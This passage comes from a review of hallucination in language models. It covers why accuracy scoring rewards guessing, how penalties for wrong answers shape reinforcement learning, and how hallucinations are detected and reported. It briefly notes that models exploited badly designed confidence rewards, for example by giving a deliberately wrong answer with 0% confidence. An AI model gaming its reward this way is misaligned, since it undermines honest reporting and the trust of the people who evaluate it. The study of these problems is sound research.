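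Kalai and colleagues confirm this with a matching upper bound. They construct a calibrated model that repeats any answer it has seen, even once, and guesses uniformly among the possible answers to the other questions. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|*E*_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*. With enough data, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

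Models also make errors for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Counting letters follows a simple pattern, but V3 was poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes word pieces instead of letters. Training text also contains falsehoods that a model can copy, and some questions are too hard for any computer, such as what an encrypted message says when the key is unknown.

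### Why guessing never loses

Later training could in principle teach the base model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training so far to accuracy scoring, which gives "I don't know" zero points. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. The same is true for models with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

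Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common such scoring is, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

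The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Abstaining may still score lower than hallucinating. Under the marking guide, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error can't replace a hallucination rate, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

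Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence, so the survey is good evidence about the scores that developers advertise but not about tests in general. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience and those in the SimpleQA family, record abstentions separately.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right is then worth

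*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average. This is above zero only if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* confident, set *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t* and solve for *k*, which gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is much better. With an 80% chance of being right, an answer is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

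The penalty reverses the ranking of systems A and B:

| Confidence threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | System A (70 right, 30 wrong) | System B (68 right, 7 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 70 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 61 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 5 |

System B scores higher than System A once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.09 points, which corresponds to a threshold of only 8%. A therefore leads only when errors carry little or no penalty.

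The net score of AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%. Using the figures in the previous section, a penalty of 3 would give Claude Fable 5.1 about 2 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, though both might abstain more often if told about the higher penalty.

Exams have long used negative marking, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how language-model tests usually apply it. First, the instructions should state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can adjust its behaviour. Second, established benchmarks such as SWE-bench should
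adopt the rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't offset the many prominent ones that reward guessing. The目标 is what they call "behavioural calibration", which means that at every stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Anyone can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

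### Training with penalties

Several groups have since built such penalties into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. These experiments also test Kalai and colleagues' central claim, because researchers can change the reward while keeping everything else the same.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with two small open models. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a factual benchmark, when the model could use retrieved documents:

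| Training | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining scores the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scores zero | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the reward treated abstentions as errors, the model almost never abstained, as the argument implies. Compared with that version, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers and lost only about 4 correct answers per 100 questions. The loss of correct answers was larger on other tests. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several linked facts, wrong answers without retrieved documents fell from 83.6% to 16.0%, but correct answers also halved, from 16.4% to 8.2%. The model left about three-quarters of the questions unanswered.

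The size of the penalty controls this trade-off. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, 11.4% of the answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.39% of the problems, so at most 63% were correct.

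Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for every error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if it does only twice as much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, which its experiments control by changing the reward for abstaining.

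### Telling a model the rule

A separate model for each penalty is impractical, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal relies on a single model that follows any threshold given in the instructions. Existing models followed such instructions badly. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, they would have scored far better by declining every question.

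Instructions to abstain can also make models abstain too often. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models about obscure facts and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B only 0.2%. The researchers next made the models guess at the questions they had declined, and found that GPT-5 mini had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

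A longer prompt worked better. It included a request for a confidence score, some principles of honesty, and a scoring rule of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its correct answers. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Just 64.5% of the model's answers were correct, so although the prompt made it more selective, it still answered too often.

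Training a single model to follow stated thresholds also failed at first. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to abstain more, but by about the same amount at every threshold, and it declined questions even at a threshold of zero. They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence with each answer and used a separate rule to withhold answers whose confidence was below the threshold.

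Their reward for stated confidence comes from averaging a rescaled version of the penalty rule over all thresholds. If *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is *v* − (*c* − *v*)². Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that without the point for correctness, a model could earn a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would earn −0.24 on average. With the point, the honest attempt earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0. Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built by averaging the *t*/(1 − *t*) rule over thresholds never favour deliberate errors. They also found models exploiting badly designed rewards on real datasets.

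Wu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. They counted a decision as good if the model gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one, with a cut-off at 50% confidence. The share of good decisions rose from 14% to 54%, which they take as evidence that calibration transfers between subjects. It does transfer to some extent, but the model could answer only about 6% of these questions correctly, so declining all of them would have scored 94%.

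*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) explained why training with stated thresholds had failed. The usual method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones then count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 9. This removes the difference in penalties that was supposed to teach the model to distinguish between thresholds.

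He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds without changing the break-even confidence. This produced a single small model that responds to the stated target. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined to answer from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, that is roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones. When required to answer every question, the model was about as accurate as one with ordinary training (57.4% against 58.2%).

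At the 90% target, the accuracy of its answers was still about 9 points too low on average, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy among the answers given was on average 38 points below the target. The model scored worse under penalties that matched the targets than it would have by declining every question. A larger, 30-billion-parameter version had the same problem. So the method works well for mathematics but poorly for the kind of fact the statistical argument began with.

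### Objections to the penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues argue that a test can fairly penalize errors using an arbitrary threshold, as long as the instructions state it. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the user and the task, and nobody can work it out for every test question. Accuracy scoring also sets a penalty, zero, which few people who rely on the answers would choose.

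The choice of penalty affects which model scores highest. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their models on logic puzzles under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors lost no points and −2.36 when each error lost 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A benchmark that reported scores at several penalties would let readers pick the one that suits their use.

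Too much abstention is a more serious worry. In the same logic-puzzle experiments, training with a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on every question. Under the penalty rule, abstaining lowers the expected score when an answer is likely enough to be right, but training doesn't always find the best policy. A moderate penalty reduces the risk, and the follow-up guesses that Zong and colleagues collected show how many correct answers a model withholds.

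Scoring is also only one cause of hallucination, as the statistical half of the argument implies. A penalty for errors discourages only answers that the model is unsure of. A model that is 95% confident in a falsehood from its training text should still answer under every threshold in the table above, and the earlier studies of measured certainty suggest that such confident errors are not rare. Reducing them requires better knowledge, cleaner data and retrieval. Kalai and colleagues reply that more accurate models won't solve the problem alone, because there are some questions that no model could answer, and the only honest response to those is to abstain.

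The weakest step in the argument is the one from leaderboards to the models that people use. The survey shows that prominent tests reward guessing, and the experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that training a model on such a reward stops it from abstaining. Neither measures how much public benchmarks influence the way developers train their models. Developers could train with a three-way reward regardless of how leaderboards score answers, and accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

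## How hallucinated answers are detected

Every hallucination rate and training penalty described so far depends on a person or program deciding that an answer is wrong. When a short question has an answer key, a program or a language model can usually decide by comparing the answer with the key. Longer answers rarely have a key, so the checker has to look for other evidence, such as a source document, the model's other answers to the same question or the model's internal activity.

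### Expert checking

The most direct method is to have specialists read each answer and mark what is false or unsupported. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, two clinical experts independently reviewed every output. A recommendation or rationale counted as a hallucination if it conflicted with current clinical guidelines or contradicted the case data. The hallucination rate was the share of cases with at least one such item, and the final score averaged the two experts' ratings. Because an average of 20% could come from two rates of 20% or from rates of 10% and 30%, the study also measured how well the experts agreed.

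The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*_o is the observed share of agreement and *p*_e is the share that chance would produce, then

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e)/(1 − *p*_e).

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two experts each flag 10 of 100 answers as hallucinated, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, or 90% of the answers. If each had flagged 10% at random, their expected agreement would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

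Real data show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from five models. The physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of each model's answers, but the average kappa was 0.61. Agreement and kappa were furthest apart for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, which answered only 13.6% and 16.6% of the questions correctly. When nearly all answers belong to one class, raters agree often even if they rarely pick out the same exceptions.

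*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared three groups who looked for errors in medical text: first-pass annotators, medical experts and professional fact checkers. Within every group, percentage agreement was moderate to high, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with any number of raters, was low. The paper recommends treating the experts' judgments as another perspective on the data rather than as the final truth.

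People without specialist training also disagree about individual claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims as factual or not and gave the same label to 73% of them. One student was wrong about each of the remaining 27%, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%.

Experts also overlook errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in health care, describes a model that identified drugs wrongly listed as asthma treatments after human reviewers had missed the errors. Researchers still test every other detector against human labels, so some of a detector's apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the labels.

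### Checking claims against a source

Claim-level checking splits an answer into single statements and compares each with evidence. For example, suppose a clinic leaflet lists only stomach upset as a side effect of metformin, and a model answering from it says that metformin "can upset the stomach and lower vitamin B12". The checker separates the two claims and passes each one, together with the leaflet, to an entailment model. This is usually a fairly small language model trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The leaflet supports the first claim but doesn't mention vitamin B12, so the second claim is a faithfulness error.

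The checker then combines the verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses one model to split the text into claims and another, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, to check them. It counts a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is. For a whole response, it takes the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, an average that low values pull down strongly, and accepts the response if the result exceeds 0.5.

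The harmonic-mean rule is more lenient towards long answers. Suppose each sound claim scores 0.95 and a false one scores 0.1. An answer with three sound claims and one false one has a harmonic mean of 0.30 and fails, while an answer with nine sound claims and the same false one has a mean of 0.51 and passes.

If the user supplied no document, the checker has to find evidence itself. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) describes methods that search the web or Wikipedia for each claim. Other methods turn a claim into a triple, such as (metformin, lowers, vitamin B12), and look it up in a structured database. Both approaches work poorly for obscure facts, recent events and material behind copyright restrictions, and the model itself is often weak on these subjects too.

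Checkers also have trouble distinguishing claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a model write an encyclopedia from memory, tested its automatic checker on 99 claims. The checker had marked 33 as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as lacking evidence, while a human expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The paper argues that the checker's errors largely cancel out in the totals. That is roughly true for supported claims, but the checker overcounted refuted claims by more than a third, which would badly inflate an estimate of the share of false claims in this sample.

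Most test sets label only whole responses as faithful or unfaithful, so they can't show whether a detector flagged the right claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore scores its system on whole responses and presents the verdicts on individual claims only as a record for human reviewers to follow.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can replace the entailment model. It receives the answer, marking instructions and often a source or reference answer, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It can follow detailed instructions and handle long or loosely worded answers. LLM judging has become the most common technique in the detection studies that Bestetti and colleagues reviewed. But a judge can also hallucinate, and if it has learned the same falsehoods as the answering model, it will approve them. *Decomposed Entailment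 for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* adds that judges may favour their own output, cost more to run and give results that are hard to reproduce.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 health-care studies that reported how often an LLM judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

LLM judges do well when the criteria are explicit. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* had a judge sort answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories that physicians used. The judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of answers. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 ratings of answers about eye care. The judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other, but it did worse on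 completeness. Outside medicine, *DocScope* (2026) tested how well newer judges could assess whether statements about long documents were factually consistent. Agreement with human labels was lowest for GPT-5.4 and highest for Qwen3.6-Plus.

| Task | Judge and people (kappa) | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting answers about surgery | 0.85 | – |
| Accuracy of eye-care answers | 0.75 and 0.79 | κ = 0.66 |
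| Completeness of eye-care answers | 0.44 and 0.47 | κ = 0.57 |
| Factual consistency with long documents | 0.77 to 0.88 | α = 0.61 |

These results don't carry over to other tasks, or even to altered versions of the same one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models used the same prompts to label the treatment advice in medical answers, and their agreement was barely above chance (average kappa 0.118).

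The choice of judge can therefore change a study's result. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used several judges to decide whether sources supported the claims of AI search systems. One human annotator labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported, because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and reported fewer unsupported claims overall. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) had two biotechnology students and two judges mark 100 answers about biomedical claims, chosen to include many difficult cases. One judge agreed very little with either student on the verdict, but more on usefulness and safety. The paper bases its main results on answers that both students rated the same, and doesn't use a judge to settle their disagreements.

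Model judges compared least favourably with human raters in a study of summaries rather than answers to questions. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, had six models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients referred for abdominal CT scans. Panels of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each of the 180 summaries. Six models, one of which had also written some of the summaries, then rated them too. The best judge's agreement with the radiologists on relevance was 0.76, measured by Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. On whether a summary contained hallucinations, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the six judges.

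Those figures may reflect even weaker agreement than they suggest. When *W* compares two sets of ratings without ties, it equals (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is their rank correlation, so unrelated ratings score 0.5 rather than 0. If each figure compares one judge with the radiologists' consensus, most of the judges did no better than chance. However, yes-or-no ratings produce many ties, which can lower *W* if the calculation doesn't correct for them.

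The judges made errors in both directions. One passed a summary that falsely attributed alcohol abuse to a heavy smoker. Another wrongly reported that a chest X-ray of 4 April 2025 was missing from the record. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to search for hallucinations, especially in complex medical text. Their evidence supports that advice for the judges they tested, which had 20 to 33 billion parameters and ran in compressed form on two graphics cards. The *DocScope* results suggest that stronger judges can do much better, though on a different task.

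### Sampling several answers

Some methods detect hallucinations without a source or a judge with outside knowledge, by asking the model the same question several times. This assumes that an invented answer will vary more than one the model learned in training. SelfCheckGPT, an early example from 2023, takes one answer and checks whether the others support or contradict each sentence in it. Related methods reword the question, or try to reconstruct it from the answer and look for a mismatch.

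Different wording doesn't always mean a different answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same in reply to a question about the capital of France, but a measure of variation in wording would treat them as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

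SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c* and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates *P*(*c*) from the probabilities the model gave to the words of each answer. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group and needs only the text.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is

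−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest value possible for three answers.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Ten identical answers score 0 even if all ten are wrong, so the method can't detect a misconception that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one,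 G12D.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer, although both versions were correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning.

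One method for longer texts split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the method measured how much the answers varied. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler adaptation that draws 25 other responses, records whether each supports, contradicts or ignores the claim, and calculates the entropy of those three verdicts. If all 25 responses contradicted the claim, the entropy would be 0, so the claim would look as safe as one that all 25 supported.

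Semantic entropy did much worse in a later, broader comparison. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, answers and marking. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Li and colleagues drew five answers per question instead of ten, tested newer models, and included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. They also used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers, so some of the labels will be wrong.

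### Signals inside the model

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Another approach needs less because it uses signals the model produces while generating a single answer. The simplest signals are the probabilities the model assigned to the word pieces it chose. Perplexity summarises these probabilities and is high when they are low. But a low probability may reflect unusual phrasing rather than uncertainty about the fact.

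Other detectors use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong, record the hidden states for each, and train a small classifier called a probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe then gives each new answer a risk score. SAPLMA works this way, while MIND trains on hidden states without human labels. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that learn to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling.

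These are some of the results from Li and colleagues on question answering, with AUROC as a percentage:

| Detector | Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Several answers | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
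| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| CCS | Hidden states | 55.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 61.7 |

The best probes beat every other method, but detectors that use hidden states don't always work well. CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false, performed close to chance on some models. Perplexity, which takes almost no computation, beat both sampling methods on all four models.

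The probes also had an advantage they would often lack in practice, because Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test questions. Detectors that needed training could therefore learn from questions much like those in the test. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier performed worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to users of closed models.

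### Which errors the detectors find

An AUROC treats all wrong answers alike. Kim and colleagues asked which kinds of wrong answer existing methods detect. They sorted questions by how a model responded when asked again in other ways. If the model got the original question wrong, the question received one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one rephrased version gets the correct answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's.
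- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, and the model never expresses uncertainty.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the correct answer, but the model admits doubt or declines to answer at least once.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change between attempts. To avoid confusion, the first two labels are replaced below with "correctable errors" and "persistent errors".

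Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, using several instructions and five settings for how the model chooses its words. Three instructions asked only for the answer, and a fourth invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). The researchers recommend using about ten paraphrases at a low temperature and reporting how the labels stabilize as more are added. Adding paraphrases can change an error's label from persistent to correctable but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

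Without the invitation to express uncertainty, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were correctable and 36% were persistent. With the invitation, 64% were correctable and 4% were persistent, because most of the persistent errors were replaced by expressions of uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues take a correct answer to any version of a question as a sign that the model has access to the knowledge. This test is lenient, since luck could account for some of the correct answers. For the typical correctable question, one model answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and the other 13%. If each guess independently had a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 40% in ten attempts and 79% in 30.

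They then ran 14 published methods on the original questions, without showing them the paraphrases or labels. The methods included SelfCheckGPT, detectors that read internal signals, and systems that try to correct answers, some by adding outside knowledge. Seven of them detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty, with these average results:

| Label | Risk score, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Risk score, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
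|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Correctable error | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained after the model had the chance to say "I don't know". Those that rely on the model's stated confidence were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty signals, internal ones were best at finding persistent errors.

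Correcting the errors was even harder than detecting them. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods fixed 29.5% of the correctable errors they detected but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed about 20% of persistent errors.

The high scores for expressed uncertainty may not be failures, because the labels apply to questions rather than single answers. If a model answers the original question falsely and without hedging, then says "I don't know" to one of the variants, the question is labeled as expressed uncertainty. But someone who read the original answer had no warning, so a detector was right to flag it. Most questions with this label in the second half of the table got it because of an invitation that was not in the tested methods' input. The first half avoids much of this problem, but only 2% of its wrongly answered questions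 have the label.

The finding about persistent errors is more convincing, because a method that looks for doubt or inconsistency has little to detect in an answer that shows neither. Even so, the miss rates varied widely between the seven methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, larger than any difference between the labels. Miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero. The study tested only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and only on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that they answered from memory.

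### Flagging an answer or publishing a rate

A detector that is good enough to pick out answers for checking can still give a badly wrong hallucination rate. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain hallucinations. It catches 80% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the 950 sound answers (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 hallucinated answers and 95 sound ones. It classifies 89.5% of the answers correctly, but gives a hallucination rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%.

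*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct this bias. Researchers have people label a sample of the answers and use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If *r* is the share of answers that the judge flags, the corrected rate is

(*r* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035/0.7, or 5%.

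The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If specificity is estimated from 100 sound answers, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The corrected rate would be 0.7% with a specificity of 87% and 8.9% with a specificity of 93%. The published confidence interval must therefore account for uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test itself.

The sample should also come from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's errors once and applying the result to every model, because a judge may be stricter with one model's answers than with another's. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the worse one ahead.

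Expert checking is good enough for a published rate if at least two people check the answers independently and the study reports a chance-corrected measure of their agreement. Claim-level checking by an entailment model or an LLM judge is also good enough if researchers measure its errors on human-labelled answers from the same task and correct the rate for those errors. An uncorrected rate from a judge is a rough estimate, and high overall agreement with human labels on another task doesn't make it more reliable.

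Sampling methods and internal signals are suitable only for flagging answers to check. They measure doubt or inconsistency rather than falsehood, and the share of answers they flag depends on where someone sets the risk-score threshold. A clinic with time to check a fifth of its system's answers would still do better to check those with the highest scores than a random fifth, as long as nobody treats the rest as verified.

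## How often evaluation papers report hallucination

Many papers that evaluate question-answering systems don't report how often the systems hallucinate. The most detailed count comes from *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health-care studies of RAG systems. Only 41 of those studies (26.1%) tested whether the retrieved documents supported the system's output. Some of the other 116 may have caught false answers by comparing them with an answer key or an expert's judgment, but published the result as an accuracy score, which mixes hallucinations with other failures.

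This evidence comes almost entirely from health care, so the figures may not hold for law, education, software or the natural sciences.

### Four ways to treat hallucination

Suppose researchers put 200 questions about metformin to a chatbot. Doctors mark 160 answers correct and 30 wrong, with no hedging in any of the wrong ones, and the chatbot declines the other 10 questions. The researchers could write this up in four ways:

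1. They report how readable the answers were and never mention hallucination.
2. They warn that chatbots can hallucinate, but give no figure for this one.
3. They report an accuracy of 80%. The remaining 20% combines the 30 hallucinated answers with the 10 abstentions.
4. They report that the chatbot hallucinated on 30 of 200 questions (15%), or in 30 of the 190 answers it gave (15.8%).

Researchers who publish only an accuracy score could often add a hallucination rate without marking the answers again, because both can come from the same marking. They can leave it out without losing information only if the system never abstains or hedges and every answer is either right or wrong, since the hallucination rate is then 100% minus the accuracy.

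Some papers instead report an average "faithfulness" score, such as 0.86 out of 1. The score shows that the researchers checked for unsupported content, but it doesn't show how many answers contained any.

### Retrieval systems in health care

The review of RAG studies is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have done without grading the quality of each study. The reviewers searched six databases for work in English from January 2024 to 14 May 2026. Of the 157 studies they included, 89 involved clinical question answering, 70 involved clinical decision support, and some involved both.

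| What the study tested | Studies | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 | 26.1% |
| Support for single claims, sentences, sources or citations | 22 | 14.0% |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |
| The quality of the retrieved material itself | 47 | 29.9% |

The rows overlap. For example, the 22 studies that checked single claims or citations are among the 41 that checked for support.

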